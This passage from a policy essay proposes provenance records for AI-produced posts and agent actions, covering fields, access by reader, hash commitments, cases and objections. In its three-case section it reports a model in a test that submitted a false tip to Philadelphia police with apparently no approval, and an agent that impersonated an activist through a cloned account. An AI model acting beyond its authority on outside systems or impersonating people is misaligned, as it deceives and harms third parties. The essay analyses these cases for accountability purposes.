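| Accountable principal | Who answers for the output, and who owns the account if that is someone else | Identifiers for AI instances, in *Provable Authority* |
| Goal | Who set the aim, and which instruction, schedule or event started the work | Prompts stored as inputs, in C2PA |
| Composition | What people and models each produced, in order | Source types and marked regions, in C2PA |
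| Approval | Who reviewed which version, what they checked and how long they took | Oversight level, in C2PA, and the Commission's test of human review |
| Execution | Which account and system carried out the action, and when | Signed requests, in Meunier and Major |
| Authority | What the agent was allowed to do, who allowed it and until when | Delegation, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* |
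| Links | Other accounts with the same principal, campaign or instructions | Platforms' rules on coordinated inauthentic behaviour |

Every entry also needs a status, which could be "declared", "logged" or "independently checked". For example, "an editor approved this" is declared if the publisher says so, logged if the publishing system recorded the editor's click, and independently checked only if an outside auditor has compared the article with the editor's notes. "Unknown" must also be a valid entry, because otherwise people will guess, and an investigator won't be able to tell the guesses from the facts.

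The approval field should describe what happened and let readers judge the review for themselves. Entries such as "opened for 72 seconds, no changes, one of 400 that day" and "compared the ridership figures with the operator's annual report, after the last AI edit" are more useful than "human reviewed".

The editing program, the agent platform and the website can log composition, execution and much of the authority field automatically, so nobody would need to fill in all seven fields by hand for every post. A person has to enter the principal and the goal, but often only once per account or project. People who type their own posts would have no record to keep.

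### Who should see which fields

A record that everyone could read would help stalkers, competitors and secret police, so the next table divides access by what each reader has to decide.

| Reader | Decision | Fields needed | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Limit, label or remove accounts | Execution, authority, links, and proof that a principal exists | Full prompts and drafts |
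| Recipient | Trust, reply or complain | Whether a model is answering, on whose behalf, and a way to reach the principal | Staff names, prompts, and the legal names of people who may speak anonymously |
| Incident investigator | Find the cause and stop a repeat | All seven for the actions concerned, with earlier versions of the instructions | Unrelated conversations |
| Court | Decide who owes what | Principal, goal, approval and authority, and others by order | Anything irrelevant to the case |

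The recipient's list is deliberately short. The matplotlib maintainer needed to reach someone who could stop the agent, and a monitored contact address could have been enough, even without a name. A customer of the fitness coach needs to know whether the coach has read the question about the knee, but doesn't need the model's version number.

Prompts are especially sensitive. C2PA warns that they may contain personal information and tells developers to get consent from whoever wrote them before including them. For example, an employee who asks a model to make a letter sound less angry probably wouldn't want the original draft published.

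The links field can be dangerous even when every entry is true. The same field that would expose the lobbying firm's 40 invented teachers would also identify the members of a dissident group. Platforms need some of this information to enforce their rules, but they have no good reason to publish it with each post.

An operator can keep a record private and still make later changes to it detectable. The operator's system would combine the record with a long random number, calculate a hash of the two, and publish only the hash when the post goes out. If a court later ordered the operator to produce the record and the random number, anyone with access to them could recalculate the hash, and a changed record would give a different result. Without the random number, an outsider could hash likely names and job titles until one matched.

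This method would expose later tampering, such as an approval that a manager invents after a complaint, but not an entry that was false from the start. An operator could still claim to have lost its records, so a host or an auditor should keep copies of the most important ones.

### Three cases

The politician's staffed account, the impersonated activist and the false tip to the Philadelphia police show how much the record adds in different cases. The entries for the politician are hypothetical, and the others are based on Anthropic's reports and press coverage.

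| | Politician's account | Impersonated activist | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way label | "Bot" or "human", depending on the tool | "Bot" while the agent replies | "Bot" |
| Principal | Politician | Opposition network | Anthropic |
| Goal | Set by politician and senior staff | Set by the network | Exercise set by Anthropic, task chosen by the model |
| Composition | Staff, perhaps with a model | Agent, in the activist's style | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
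| Approval | Senior aide | Unclear for live replies | Apparently nobody |
| Execution | Staff or scheduling tool | Agent, through a cloned account | The model, in an automated test |
| Authority | Office's rules for posting | None from the activist | Permission to perform tasks on web pages, none from the police |
| Links | Office's other accounts | Other workspaces with the same instructions | Other runs of the same test |

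For the politician, the bot-or-human label changes whenever the office switches between typing posts and scheduling them, even though nothing a voter cares about has changed. The record of origin is more stable, but for most posts it adds little to the name at the top of the account. It is useful when something goes wrong, such as when the account publishes a false claim about an opponent. The approval field would then show whether the aide had missed the error or a model had inserted it after the aide had finished. The office could keep that field private unless there was a legal dispute.

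The record would contain much more information about the activist's account than the label does, but its operators would never have completed it truthfully. A credential of his own might have protected his contacts better. If he had usually signed important messages with a private key stored outside Telegram, the operators could have copied his account and his style but not his signature. However, few people sign their chats with friends, and a missing signature would alarm only someone who expected one.

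Investigators can still use the fields as a list of what to look for. Anthropic could reconstruct most of the entries in the table from files the operators left on the agent platform. Investigators can also tell from the gap in the approval field which logs to ask for next.

The Philadelphia tip is the best case for attaching a record of origin in advance, since nobody wanted to deceive the police. With a signed request and a contact address, the police could have asked Anthropic about the tip on the day it arrived. The label "bot" would also have been correct, but it wouldn't have told them whom to contact.

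The police could not have solved the problem by accepting tips only from credentialed visitors, because witnesses to a murder may have good reasons not to identify themselves. A control on Anthropic's side would have been better. Permitting the test system to read pages but not submit forms would have stopped the tip.

### Objections

Anonymous speakers have the most to fear from a system of records. A government that can order a platform to remove "false accounts" can also order it to name the people behind them, and databases leak. Having an independent custodian hold the principal's name makes abuse harder but not impossible.

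Anonymity is already weakening for other reasons. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models can identify the human or AI author of a single text, and that they tend to be more accurate when they are more familiar with the writer. A famous columnist writing under a false name is therefore probably easier to identify than an unknown dissident. This doesn't justify collecting names as well, because a signed record would be evidence against the dissident, who could dismiss a match on style as a guess.

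A sensible rule would require records of origin from organisations and from agents that act on other people's systems, but exempt private individuals' own speech. A dissident who uses a chatbot to correct her grammar would not have to provide a record, but if she set up an agent to write to thousands of strangers, she would have to give a custodian a way to reach her. That requirement would still be a burden on her, and a country without independent courts should not impose it.

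False declarations are a different problem, because the people with the most to hide have the most reason to lie. De Bie (2026) encountered a mild version of it in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, which recorded whether each new paper in two fields over five days in September had an AI statement. If a paper had no statement, a reader cannot tell whether it involved no AI or its authors did not disclose it.

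Audits can make lying riskier. Suppose a company falsely claims careful approval in 10% of its records. An auditor who inspects 30 of them at random has a 96% chance of picking at least one false claim (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the auditor recognises only half of the false claims, the chance of catching at least one is still 79%. Audits work for companies that have an address and a reputation, but a troll farm abroad will not admit the auditor. Its signed false claims can still help prove intent if investigators identify the operators by other means.

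Many models will also run outside any scheme, because nobody can force a program on a private computer to attach an identifier. A missing record will therefore be ambiguous for a long time. Suppose that 1% of posts are deceptive and that 1% of those carry a convincing record. If 10% of honest posts carry a record, a post without one has a 1.1% chance of being deceptive, barely above the original 1%. If 95% of honest posts carry one, the chance rises to 17%, so most posts without a record would still be honest.

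Platforms should therefore not treat a missing record of origin as proof of anything, however popular the schemes become. They can ask for credentials before an agent takes a consequential action, such as making a payment, opening accounts in bulk or changing someone's data. Even an operator who runs a model at home needs the receiving service to accept those requests. Platforms should not require credentials for posting an opinion.

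The last objection is that nearly everything will soon be "AI-assisted", so a record of AI use will tell people nothing. This is a strong objection to that label. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences should require detailed disclosures, and begins with his own. He wrote all the text himself and used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, recall words and help with the bibliography. "AI-assisted" would describe both his essay and the two cryptography papers in which a model supplied the core ideas.

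His two-sentence disclosure avoids the problem by stating which jobs the model did. The composition field should do the same, and it can leave out contributions that would not change anyone's decision. It can usually omit spelling corrections, but it should record the deletion of "not" from a safety notice, even though that is a smaller edit than most spelling checks make.
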